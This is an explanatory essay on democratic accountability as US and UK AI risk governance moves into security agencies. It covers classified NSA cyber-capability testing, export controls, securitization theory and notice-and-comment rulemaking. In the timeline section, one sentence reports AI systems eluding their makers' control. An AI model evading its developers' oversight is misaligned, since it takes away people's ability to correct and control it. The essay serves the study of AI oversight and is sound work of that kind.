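# Democratic accountability when AI risk governance moves into security agencies

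## What it means to move AI risk into security agencies

Since 2025, several governments have given security bodies, or civilian bodies using security powers, a larger role in assessing and limiting the risks of advanced AI. These bodies focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials test the models for dangerous abilities, decide which results are alarming, and sometimes bar a company from releasing or exporting something. Democratic accountability here depends on whether anyone outside the agency can make those officials explain their decisions and, if necessary, change them.

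Two American procedures show how much the public's access to government decisions can vary. A federal agency that writes an ordinary safety rule usually publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment. The agency must reply to the significant comments when it issues the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs this process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the defence department, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials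 may share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody else can read the test or learn what the threshold is.

Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compared the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting. In those areas the government also makes judgements about public safety, but with some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok, who directs research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, concedes that classification has a purpose, because an adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect. That seems right for the test items, but it is a weaker argument for the rest of the arrangement. The order does not require an unclassified summary to Congress or provide a role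 for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A government could add both without revealing any test questions.

### Four arrangements

AI governance "moving into security" can mean different things. In the simplest case, an intelligence or defence agency takes over the task, as when the NSA director decides whether a commercial model has crossed a threshold. Such an agency brings staff with security clearances and knowledge of real attacks. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2026) judged that a review before release may help the government find vulnerabilities earlier. A security agency also brings its classification rules and, as Hickok stresses, a culture built around secrecy.

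A civilian department can also use security powers while remaining civilian. Export control is the main example in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips and other civilian technologies with military uses a company may sell abroad. Commerce officials make these decisions under a security statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which exempts them from most of the usual duties under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). These powers reach far into ordinary commerce. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, points out that once a state controls the hardware, a company's decision about how far to scale its models becomes a matter of foreign policy.

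Sometimes a civilian institute takes on a security mission without leaving its department. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It stayed in the science and technology department and formed a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned at the time that scrutiny "under the banner of security" could be piecemeal or superficial and clear systems before they were ready. She was concerned more about the quality of the testing and its independence from industry than about any loss of civilian control. An institute like this mostly tests and advises. It cannot ban a model, so the important questions are who learns its results and who has to act on them.

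All of these differ from a civilian regulator acting under an ordinary statute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, runs cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with this agency's work. The comparison is fair because in both cases the government checks a private product for danger.

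One measure can combine several of these arrangements. Order 14409 requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build the test and a voluntary framework for early access to models. They must consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement agency. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left the proper roles for technical work, such as developing the benchmark, unclear.

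### Why the name on the door settles little

Keeping AI risk work in a civilian body does not guarantee openness, as the record of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows. The centre has never belonged to an intelligence agency, yet Hickok cites news from June 2026 that the administration had asked it to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both officials spoke anonymously, so their claim needs some caution. The end of publication is much better established; members of Congress had been asking about it since August. Some people argued that closeness to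 the president could bring the centre prominence and money, both of which would be useful given its budget of $10 million a year.

The secrecy around AI testing began before the turn to security. NIST had earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. Security agencies also sometimes work openly. The Transportation Security Administration, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published draft cybersecurity rules for pipelines in 2024 and took comments on them.

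Davutoğlu writes that integration with security "tends to" bring executive coordination, classified evaluation and less transparency. This is plausible, but it describes a general tendency without a count of cases, and it doesn't show how accountable any particular body is. Judging that requires a definition precise enough to check.

### Accountability, transparency and participation

Scholars of public administration most often start from the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could test. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The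 forum, which might be a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

Under this definition, the actor must have an obligation, even an informal one, to explain itself, so an agency that chooses whom to brief and when does not qualify. The explanation must go to a particular forum, which rules out a press campaign aimed at the general public. Scholars have argued over whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens sided with those who include them, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. But he preferred the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman often gets results without any formal power to punish, and a minister may lose office through unwritten rules or bad publicity. The forum need not impose the consequence itself; for example,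 an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in conscientious officials. The difference matters for security agencies because their directors may act as responsible public servants should without having to answer to anybody in particular.

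Transparency differs from accountability, since an agency could post every test result online and never have to take a question about them. Bovens treats open government and freedom of information as prerequisites for accountability because they supply forums with facts, but they do not create a forum. His definition also doesn't require the forum to meet in public, so an intelligence agency that answers fully to a closed committee with power over its budget counts as accountable even if the public sees almost nothing. That may not be enough for a democracy. In the democratic view of accountability that Bovens describes, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. If the committee cannot tell voters what it has heard, the representatives' accountability to voters is weak.

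Participation means having a say before a decision, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also notes. Bovens criticised the European Commission for blurring the two when it promised more consultation in the name of accountability. Decision-makers can consult people and then ignore them without having to justify it. Participation was also selective in the American framework for early access to models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that White House staff went over the finished text with companies in August, although the administration did not plan to publish it. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is unusual because it ties participation to accountability. Anyone may comment, the agency has to give reasons, and a court can review those reasons.

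A lawsuit over that framework shows that government offices outside the intelligence agencies also withhold records on AI risk governance. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter, found no court ruling on the matter. The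 letter covered four defendants, none of them an intelligence agency (two White House offices, the Treasury and BIS).

In this suit, the government had to list each record and give a legal ground for withholding it, and a judge can reject that ground and order the record's release. This makes the government fully accountable for the secrecy, but not for the testing. If Protect Democracy won outright, the public could read all 60 pages, including the framework. That would be a real gain in transparency, but no one would gain the right to question the NSA director about why one model counts as covered and another does not.

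### The six questions

Six questions help apply the definition to particular bodies. The questions about publication and prior comment concern transparency and participation. Bovens distinguishes these from accountability, but whether accountability works often depends on them.

1. Who decides, and under what law? A forum needs to know whom to summon. Bovens writes of a "problem of many hands": when a decision has crossed many desks, outsiders struggle to establish who is answerable for it. The law matters because a court needs a standard to measure the decision against. Trump based Order 14409 on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no particular statute as its source.

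2. What does the body publish? Criteria, results and reasons are separate things, and a body may release one and keep the others. With the criteria alone, outsiders can prepare for a decision but cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly.

3. Who may comment beforehand? Companies under review nearly always get a hearing of some kind. Their competitors, independent researchers and the people whom a dangerous model might harm often do not, and they may know things that the companies have no reason to mention.

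4. What do legislators learn, and when? Members who hear of a plan in advance can object to it or attach conditions. Members who hear of it from the newspapers can hold a hearing, by which time a model may have been on the market, or off it, for months.

5. Who can review the decision? Courts, inspectors general and auditors look for different faults, and secrecy hampers them to different degrees. Order 14409 includes a clause, common in executive orders, under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company or citizen would therefore have to rest a challenge on some other law.

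6. What can force a change? The power to find fault and the power to correct it frequently lie with different bodies. A court order, a budget cut, a new statute or a minister's fear of losing office can all do it. A critical report by itself may not.

Bovens distinguishes three purposes of accountability: popular control, protection against abuse of power, and learning from mistakes. A body can do well on some of these and badly on others, and the purposes can conflict. Judicial review, for example, may restrain an agency while limiting what elected legislators can do. More control is not always better, since very strict control can lead officials to follow procedure and stop noticing whether the policy works. In AI testing, learning deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the methods are new and few people are in a position to find an error in a secret benchmark.

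### From February 2025 to late 2026

Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift since then from safety, such as building human values into models, towards security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June. The pace rose in 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In June, Trump issued Order 14409 and, three days later, a memorandum on AI for national security. The same month, a government demand made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House finished its framework at the start of August and kept the text private. In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading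 companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. By then, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. No legislature voted on any of these steps, which presidents, ministers and officials took under powers they already held or said they held.

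## The claim that routine security work escapes democratic debate

Scholars of critical security studies, a branch of international relations, use the idea of securitization to explain how work can move into security bodies without a legislative vote. Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security, with the powers and limits on debate that this brings. In the older account, a leader publicly declares a threat and asks for special powers. A later account describes routine securitization, which happens through tests, staffing, licences and data sharing, without a public declaration. The claim that security work escapes democratic debate belongs to the later account, but it grew out of a disagreement with the older one.

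### Security as a declaration

The standard text of the older account is *Security* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, often known as the Copenhagen School. They kept the traditional link between security and survival but did not confine it to armies. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they allowed for matters of life and death in five sectors (military, environmental, economic, societal and political) and asked how people construct an issue as one of these matters. They found the answer in the philosophy of language. Some utterances perform an action as well as describe something, and E-International Relations' introductory text *Securitisation Theory* repeats the book's examples of betting, promising and naming a ship. A minister who calls something a threat to the nation's survival also performs a speech act, claiming permission to act outside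 the normal rules.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the parts of a complete case of securitization. Somebody with standing (the securitizing actor) says that a danger threatens the survival of something valued (the referent object) and calls for extraordinary measures, and an audience accepts or rejects the call. One example in the paper is a 2023 statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object is humanity. The analysis does not depend on whether the danger is real, because securitization succeeds when the portrayal persuades the audience.

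Wæver had already raised the political worry in an earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He wrote that a state which names a development a security problem claims "a special right" to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Opposing a government on a security issue is like playing a game against someone who can change the rules at any time. Wæver therefore doubted that campaigners for the environment or for migrants gained much by adopting the word "security", since it evokes threat and defence and gives the state the leading role. He also thought that power holders would sometimes call something a security problem for their own ends, and that no definition could easily prevent this.

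One democratic advantage of a declaration is that people can see it happen. It has a date and a speaker, and its audience can reject it. A parliament can vote down emergency powers, or grant them for six months and ask for a report. The Copenhagen School feared that talk of survival would cut debate short, but its model at least includes a point where debate can start.

### From speech to routine

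Several critics thought that this model left out most of the daily work of security organisations. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, called it too narrow because it concentrates on the speech of dominant actors and on the moment of intervention. Balzacq (2005) argued that a speech-act view is a poor basis for studying security practices in real situations, partly because many statements about security break the sincerity rule, which requires speakers to mean what the act implies. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a field still divided, after 35 years of debate, between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpreters. The argument about parliaments comes mainly from the sociological side.

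Didier Bigo's *Security and Immigration* (2002) is one of the founding texts of this argument. It shifts attention from politicians' speeches to the police officers, border officials and intelligence analysts who manage unease for a living. These professionals compete for missions and budgets. Their databases, statistics and risk profiles let them say with authority who is dangerous, and they use the credibility they earned against terrorists or spies to take on new targets such as migrants. By the time a politician speaks about a problem, they have usually defined it in terms that suit their tools. Bigo's account suggests that an agency specialising in cyber operations would treat AI danger mainly as cyber danger. Order 14409 does define covered frontier models by their cyber capabilities, which is consistent with Bigo's account but also with the simpler explanation that the models had become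 good at hacking.

Sarah Léonard turned the idea into a procedure that other researchers could repeat. Her *EU Border Security and Migration into the European Union* (2010) examined Frontex, the agency that coordinates operations at the European Union's external borders. She counted a practice as securitizing if authorities normally use it against things widely regarded as threats, such as drug trafficking or terrorism, or if it was out of the ordinary for the policy in question. She judged that all of the agency's main activities qualified, including joint patrols, border guard training, risk analysis and joint return flights. She did not infer that Frontex had driven the policy on its own, and she asked for more research on its relations with the EU's institutions.

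Léonard showed that an agency can securitize an issue through its work, without a speech. Whether that work escaped democratic control is a separate question, and the later history of Frontex is mixed. The agency operated under a public EU regulation, and in October 2022 the European Parliament refused to sign off on its 2020 accounts. Its director had resigned that spring after an investigation by the EU's anti-fraud office. Frontex therefore had a forum to answer to and faced consequences, but the consequences came many years after its practices were established.

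In *What's in an act?* (2011), Jef Huysmans called these small practices "little security nothings", banal devices and procedures that have heavily displaced the politically prominent speech act. Examples include writing an algorithm that sorts travellers and routinely collecting data. Huysmans thought that speech-act theory had an elitist picture of politics, in which everything important happens when a sovereign takes a grave decision. If nobody takes such a decision, it becomes hard to say what would count as a political act. In *Security Unbound* (2014), he distinguished security work that relies on enemies or sudden threats to life from what he called assembling suspicion. This second kind pieces together a picture of a possible suspect from many scraps of information, and can go on indefinitely without an emergency.

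### The argument step by step

Huysmans (2016), in *Democratic curiosity in times of surveillance*, set out the democratic side most fully. He began by asking how much surveillance democracies can tolerate, a question from a study written for the European Parliament after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents on mass surveillance in 2013. Huysmans noticed that this question assumes democratic institutions could enforce a limit if they had the will to choose one. He doubted this because of how modern surveillance works. For example, a railway company gathers data on journeys to run its trains better, and a counter-terrorism unit later uses the same data to follow suspects. The information passes through private firms, cables and legal instruments, with no clear centre, while parliaments and courts are still bound to a territory and a set of institutions. Huysmans called this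 a "mismatch" between the organisation of surveillance power and the organisation of the democratic power that should limit it.

Neither Huysmans nor Bigo puts the argument in numbered form, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Parliaments, courts and newspapers respond mostly to events, such as a bill, a declaration of emergency or an order against a named person.
2. Much security work contains no such event. It consists of small technical acts, such as setting a threshold or linking two databases, and each looks too minor to debate.
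3. Together, these acts change what the state can do to people and companies as much as a declared measure would.
4. Many public and private bodies carry out the acts, so no single official controls the total or answers for it.
5. Security power can therefore grow a great deal without parliament ever having a moment at which to say no.

The argument depends on its first step more than it seems to. Legislatures also have tools they can use without waiting for an event. They vote on budgets every year, keep standing committees, and can write statutes that expire unless members renew them. An expiry date creates the occasion for debate that routine security work is supposed to lack. If those tools work on security agencies, the conclusion fails even if the second and third steps are true.

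The fourth step applies better to surveillance than to AI testing. Data about travellers and shoppers passes through thousands of organisations. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Order 14409 leaves the decision on each model to the NSA director, so Congress would know whom to summon.

The claim has stronger and weaker versions. According to the announcement of a 2014 lecture by Huysmans, published in openDemocracy's *Open University lecture* (2014), traditional democratic institutions were "severely limited" in their power over diffuse security practice. Two years later Huysmans described his claim as "more modest". He wrote that court claims and public accountability procedures remained important because they keep the legitimacy of surveillance in dispute, but his point was that nobody should assume they work. Krzysztof Śliwiński, in the *Polish Journal of Political Science*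 (2026), returns to the stronger version. He describes "securitism", a permanent state of managed insecurity in which bureaucracy, experts and partnerships with private firms wear down democratic oversight. He illustrates this with counter-terrorism, COVID-19, immigration and AI-driven surveillance, but does not measure how much oversight existed before and after.

The modest version of this claim is hard to dispute because it implies little about any particular agency, but the strong version is worth testing.

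### Predictions and counter-evidence

Applied to the six questions about who decides, what the body publishes and so on, the strong version leads to fairly definite expectations.

| Question | What to expect if the claim is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | Several offices make small decisions under old or general powers | One named official decides under a statute written for the task |
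| What does the body publish? | Announcements and general guidance, while the working criteria stay internal | Criteria and reasons, before they take effect |
| Who may comment beforehand? | Companies and security professionals, in private | Anyone, with a duty on officials to reply |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | They learn late, often from a leak or the press | A committee hears of the plan in time to amend or refuse it |
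| Who can review the decision? | Reviewers who see single acts and find each one lawful | A court or auditor who examines the whole programme |
| What can force a change? | Only a scandal, after which the practice returns in another form | A vote, ruling or budget cut that ends the practice for good |

The entry on legislators is the most informative because the argument is mainly about timing. Nearly every security programme gets some debate eventually. If legislators learned of a practice only after agencies had hired the staff and companies had adapted to it, the claim still holds even if much heated debate followed.

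Parliament's silence about a security practice is weak evidence on its own that the practice escapes democratic debate. Members may know about the practice and approve of it, or they may find it dull. To support the claim, a researcher has to show that members lacked the information or the opportunity to object. A legislature that receives a proper briefing and does nothing has failed in some way, but the security agency has not evaded it.

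The public fight over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk also fits the claim poorly. The designation was a declared measure with a date and an official behind it, and there was a court to hear the company's complaint. The older theory of declarations describes this case better than the newer theory does.

The claim risks becoming one that no evidence could count against. Huysmans asks whether debates on surveillance give only "a semblance of democratic control" while the practices carry on elsewhere. He also reports the criticism that demands for privacy led the industry to build more refined surveillance tools. This is sometimes true, but if every successful reform is treated as a more refined form of surveillance, success can't be distinguished from failure. A fair test has to let some outcomes count as success. If a court or legislature makes officials stop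 something they wanted to continue, democratic control has worked, even if they later find something else to do. Huysmans leaves room for this, since he reports, and does not dismiss, the view that privacy disputes have affected how surveillance tools develop.

### Parliaments that debate security

The most direct challenge comes from Andrew Neal's *Security as Politics* (2019), which uses archives and interviews with politicians to follow security in British political life from the 1980s onwards. Neal accepts that ministers once kept the subject to themselves and most members of Parliament left it alone. But he argues that security has since become part of ordinary professional politics, with committee inquiries and disputes over legislation. In his account, critical scholars still treat security as the opposite of politics even though it no longer is.

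Neal and the practice theorists are partly describing the same development. Governments widened the meaning of security to include floods, pandemics and computer networks, and civilian departments acquired security tasks. Bigo and Huysmans see this as spreading the habits of security professionals into everyday administration. But a parliamentary committee already oversees a civilian department, and it continues to do so when the department takes on security work. This is one reason to expect more scrutiny of an AI body inside a science ministry than of one inside an intelligence agency.

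Neal's evidence is about how much politicians engage with security, and it doesn't show that they control it. A committee can hold an inquiry and publish a good report without ever seeing the classified part of the programme. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a possible consequence. Still, the second and third columns of the table predict different behaviour from Parliament, and on that point Neal's history favours the third.

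Germany is a harder case because it concerns intelligence services. Hendrik Hegemann's *Toward 'Normal' Politics?* (2018) studied how oversight of those services became politically contested in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. After the Snowden disclosures, members set up a committee of inquiry in 2014, and in 2016 the Bundestag passed new laws on the foreign intelligence service and on its own oversight panel. Secret technical cooperation with foreign agencies had become a subject of party politics, which would be unlikely if routine security work escaped democratic debate. The question mark in Hegemann's title is still sensible, because the 2016 legislation gave a legal footing to much of the foreign surveillance that had caused the scandal. Someone who believes routine work escapes debate would say that this is how practices survive reform. In 2020, seven years after the leak, the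 Federal Constitutional Court held that central parts of the foreign intelligence law violated fundamental rights, and the Bundestag had to rewrite it.

Campaigners have used international courts too. *Making Digital Surveillance Unacceptable?* (2021) examined public mobilisations against mass surveillance and challenges before the European Court of Human Rights, using interviews, written submissions, hearings and judgments. According to the article, defenders of surveillance move towards general claims, such as the security of everyone, while critics who appeal to democracy move towards particular ones. That may help explain why a small technical practice can still become a public dispute, provided someone shows what it did to a particular person or group.

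This is real evidence against the strong version of the claim. Huysmans concedes as much about Snowden, whose leak he calls a "classic case" of people contesting centralised state security through familiar democratic processes. Newspapers published, parliaments demanded explanations, and the public argued about legality. He replies that this account covers only the visible centre of a much wider system. A more practical reply is that everything depended on one man breaking the law. Without the leak, the Bundestag would have had nothing to inquire into and the campaigners would have struggled to prove they had a case. The Snowden affair supports the claim about when legislators learn of security work, but counts against it on what can force a change.

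Paul Roe raises a different objection. Securitization theorists generally treat securitization as bad for democracy because it weakens scrutiny of political elites. In *Is Securitization a 'Negative' Concept?* (2012), Roe disputes that lawmaking under the pressure of security lacks deliberation. Even when a government hurries a bill through, members can speak against it, propose amendments and ask for a later review. This is a good answer to the Copenhagen School, which had drawn the line between normal and extraordinary politics too sharply. It is a weaker answer to Huysmans, because Roe defends the quality of parliamentary debate on legislation, and the worry about routine practice is that there is no legislation to debate. Roe's argument may even support that worry, because if emergency bills do attract scrutiny, an official who wants to avoid it has a reason to prefer an internal procedure.

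### Most administration escapes debate too

A sceptic could accept that small technical acts escape democratic debate but question whether security has anything to do with it. No parliament debates how a food inspector samples lettuce. Congress passes a few hundred laws in a two-year term, while federal agencies issue thousands of rules, and below the rules are manuals, test methods and staffing plans that no member will ever read. Government would stop if legislators had to approve them all. NIST's agreements to test AI models were civilian, and they did not provide for public transparency either. If parliament has no chance to reject ordinary civilian work either, the lack of debate comes from bureaucracy in general rather than from security.

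The usual reply is that ordinary administration has substitutes for parliamentary debate, such as notice-and-comment rulemaking in the United States. Food inspectors must act under a published standard, which a producer can dispute. Legislators left the details to a procedure in which other people could debate them. Governments often exempt security work from such procedures or classify the records that people would need to take part.

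Secrecy also undermines oversight that relies on complaints. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators search an agency's activities for faults, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints from people the agency has affected. Congress prefers fire alarms, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought this rational because it saves time and directs attention to what voters care about. But fire alarms work only if people know that an agency has affected them, and a traveller whom an algorithm has marked as suspicious may never find out. In AI testing, the company knows that officials are holding up its model and can complain to Congress or go to court, but people who might suffer from a model that officials wrongly cleared don't know that officials made a judgement.

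Under these replies, the claim still holds, but the cause is exemptions and classification rather than the routine character of the work. If so, a legislature can fix much of the problem by requiring publication, comment and review, and security rules that go through an open procedure should get ordinary levels of debate. Openness will help less if the routine character of the work is the cause, because the acts will still be too small and technical for outsiders to follow, and the public comments will come from the same few companies as before. Comparing an open security procedure with a closed one can therefore distinguish the two explanations, as can comparing a security agency with a civilian one that does similar work. Without a comparison like the one with a civilian agency, a finding that legislators knew little about an AI test proves nothing about security in particular.

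### What studies of AI have measured

Research that applies securitization theory to AI is recent and has mostly counted words. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 speech acts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

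Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the results to distinguish two ways of speaking about security. Threat language identifies an enemy and urgent danger, and it justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language deals with conditions that might lead to harm, and it justifies precautions and safety margins. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk language. "Regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of its codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Two of the texts used neither kind of language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes how it speaks. They also consider whether the party in power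 matters, since threat language was more common under the first Trump administration, but they call that inconclusive.

The mandate explanation is plausible, but the percentages depend heavily on a document's subject. The most militarised text with a reported figure, at 43.7 per cent, was *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. The service writes such reports so that members of Congress can question the executive. The report helps legislators hold security officials to account, yet it scores higher on militarisation than one from a commission urging the country to compete with China, so vocabulary is a poor guide to who escapes scrutiny.

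Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language to threat language because they think it fits with conventional regulation, makes international cooperation easier and could eventually return AI to normal politics. They note that requiring developers to report test results, as Biden's order did, resembles what drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already do. Huysmans and Bigo would be less comfortable with this, since they argue that administrators' quiet management of risk escapes parliamentary scrutiny. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that risk-based securitization can make insecurity seem permanent, and they describe it as turning exceptional threats into routine regulation. Whether that routine is democratic depends on its procedures, such as who can comment and who can review, and not on the wording of an executive order alone.

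Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. They built a network for each place, in which words are points and a line joins two words that tend to occur close together, within a moving window of 15 terms. To measure the tie between two words x and y they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

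NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] ÷ (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the EU texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health" (0.517), and the best-connected procedural terms concerned certification, such as "conformity assessment". Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify. In the American texts, "safety" was tied to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). They read this as an engineer's idea of a system that performs well, with oversight spread across sectors such as education and finance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). On their account, the three governments use the same words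 for different things, which makes coordination hard even when everyone wants it.

The European result is based on a lot of text, since "safety" and "health" share 715 windows. The American result looks fragile. "Robustness" and "reliability" each occur in only 15 windows, the number a single mention produces when the window is 15 terms long. "Finance", supposedly part of the core through which the United States implements its policy, appears six times in the American collection. The collection also includes Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, so it describes an approach the government has partly abandoned.

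Neither study tests the claim about routine practice, because both examine what governments and experts wrote. Such texts don't show a threshold that officials set in a classified annex or an employee on loan from an intelligence agency. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts present an ideal of governance that may differ from its enforcement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discuss texts from 2024 or earlier, before Britain and the United States renamed their institutes and before the NSA received its new role.

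Muller (2025) writes more directly about practice in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, a short commentary on Britain for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Some British officials called the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 a "Sputnik moment", and Muller describes how policymakers then hurried to fit AI into existing cybersecurity frameworks. Bigo found something similar among border police. Muller warns that reliance on technical experts and industry partners can narrow debate, but gives no example of a debate that failed to take place. Finding one would require other records, such as the date a committee first heard of a test, the drafts companies saw before the committee did, and any changes officials made because a member objected. Guo and Zhang recommend case studies and fieldwork on daily administrative routines. Léonard's method of examining an agency's activities one by one would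 suit an AI testing body well, provided the researcher also asked who outside the agency knew about each activity at the time.

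## Commerce's AI rules of 2024 and 2025, and how public rulemaking works

Two rules from BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, allow a nearly direct comparison of an open and a closed security procedure. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers of very large AI models to report to it, and it asked the public for comments. In January 2025 it issued a much broader rule on exports of AI chips and models, which took effect before anyone could comment. Both rules dealt with the same technology under the same president, but they relied on different statutes, to which Congress had attached different duties.

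### From a draft to a courtroom

Ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking follows 5 U.S.C. 553, the APA's section on making rules. The agency first publishes a proposal that names its legal authority and sets out either the rule's text or the issues at stake. BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2024) based the reporting plan on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

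BIS would then have sent the company questions about its security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A notice like this lets citizens learn what officials intend while officials can still change the plan, and lets companies object before spending money on compliance. Judges can also compare the final rule with the proposal, because courts strike down final rules that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal.

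Next, anyone can comment, without a lawyer or a personal stake in the matter. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period, and BIS allowed 30 days. Companies could mark parts of their submissions as confidential, but they also had to file a public version, so rivals and researchers could dispute what they said. The comments become part of the record before a court, and a company that didn't raise an objection in the comment period may be unable to raise it there.

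The agency must then answer the significant comments. The statute requires only a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, but judges have long required a reply to any objection that would change the rule if it were correct. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) overstate this duty by writing that agencies must respond to all comments. An agency can answer a thousand similar letters in one paragraph. From the agency's answers, citizens learn why officials rejected a suggestion, companies can find weaknesses in the officials' reasoning, and judges can test it. The government generally cannot defend a rule later with reasons it did not give at the time.

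A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Congress can overturn it by joint resolution, which the president may veto. Anyone with a concrete injury can sue, and under section 706 a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), established that officials must justify removing a rule as well as making one. The federal car-safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court rejected the repeal because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency's decision is also arbitrary if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend or if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence.

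Companies outside a regulated industry can sometimes sue, as the insurer State Farm did. The reporting plan left less room for such suits. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, expected that any lawsuit would probably have to come from an AI developer covered by the rule. BIS estimated that there would be between zero and 15 of these developers. A resident who thought the threshold was too high could have said so in a public comment but probably could not have sued.

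### Three statutes, three sets of duties

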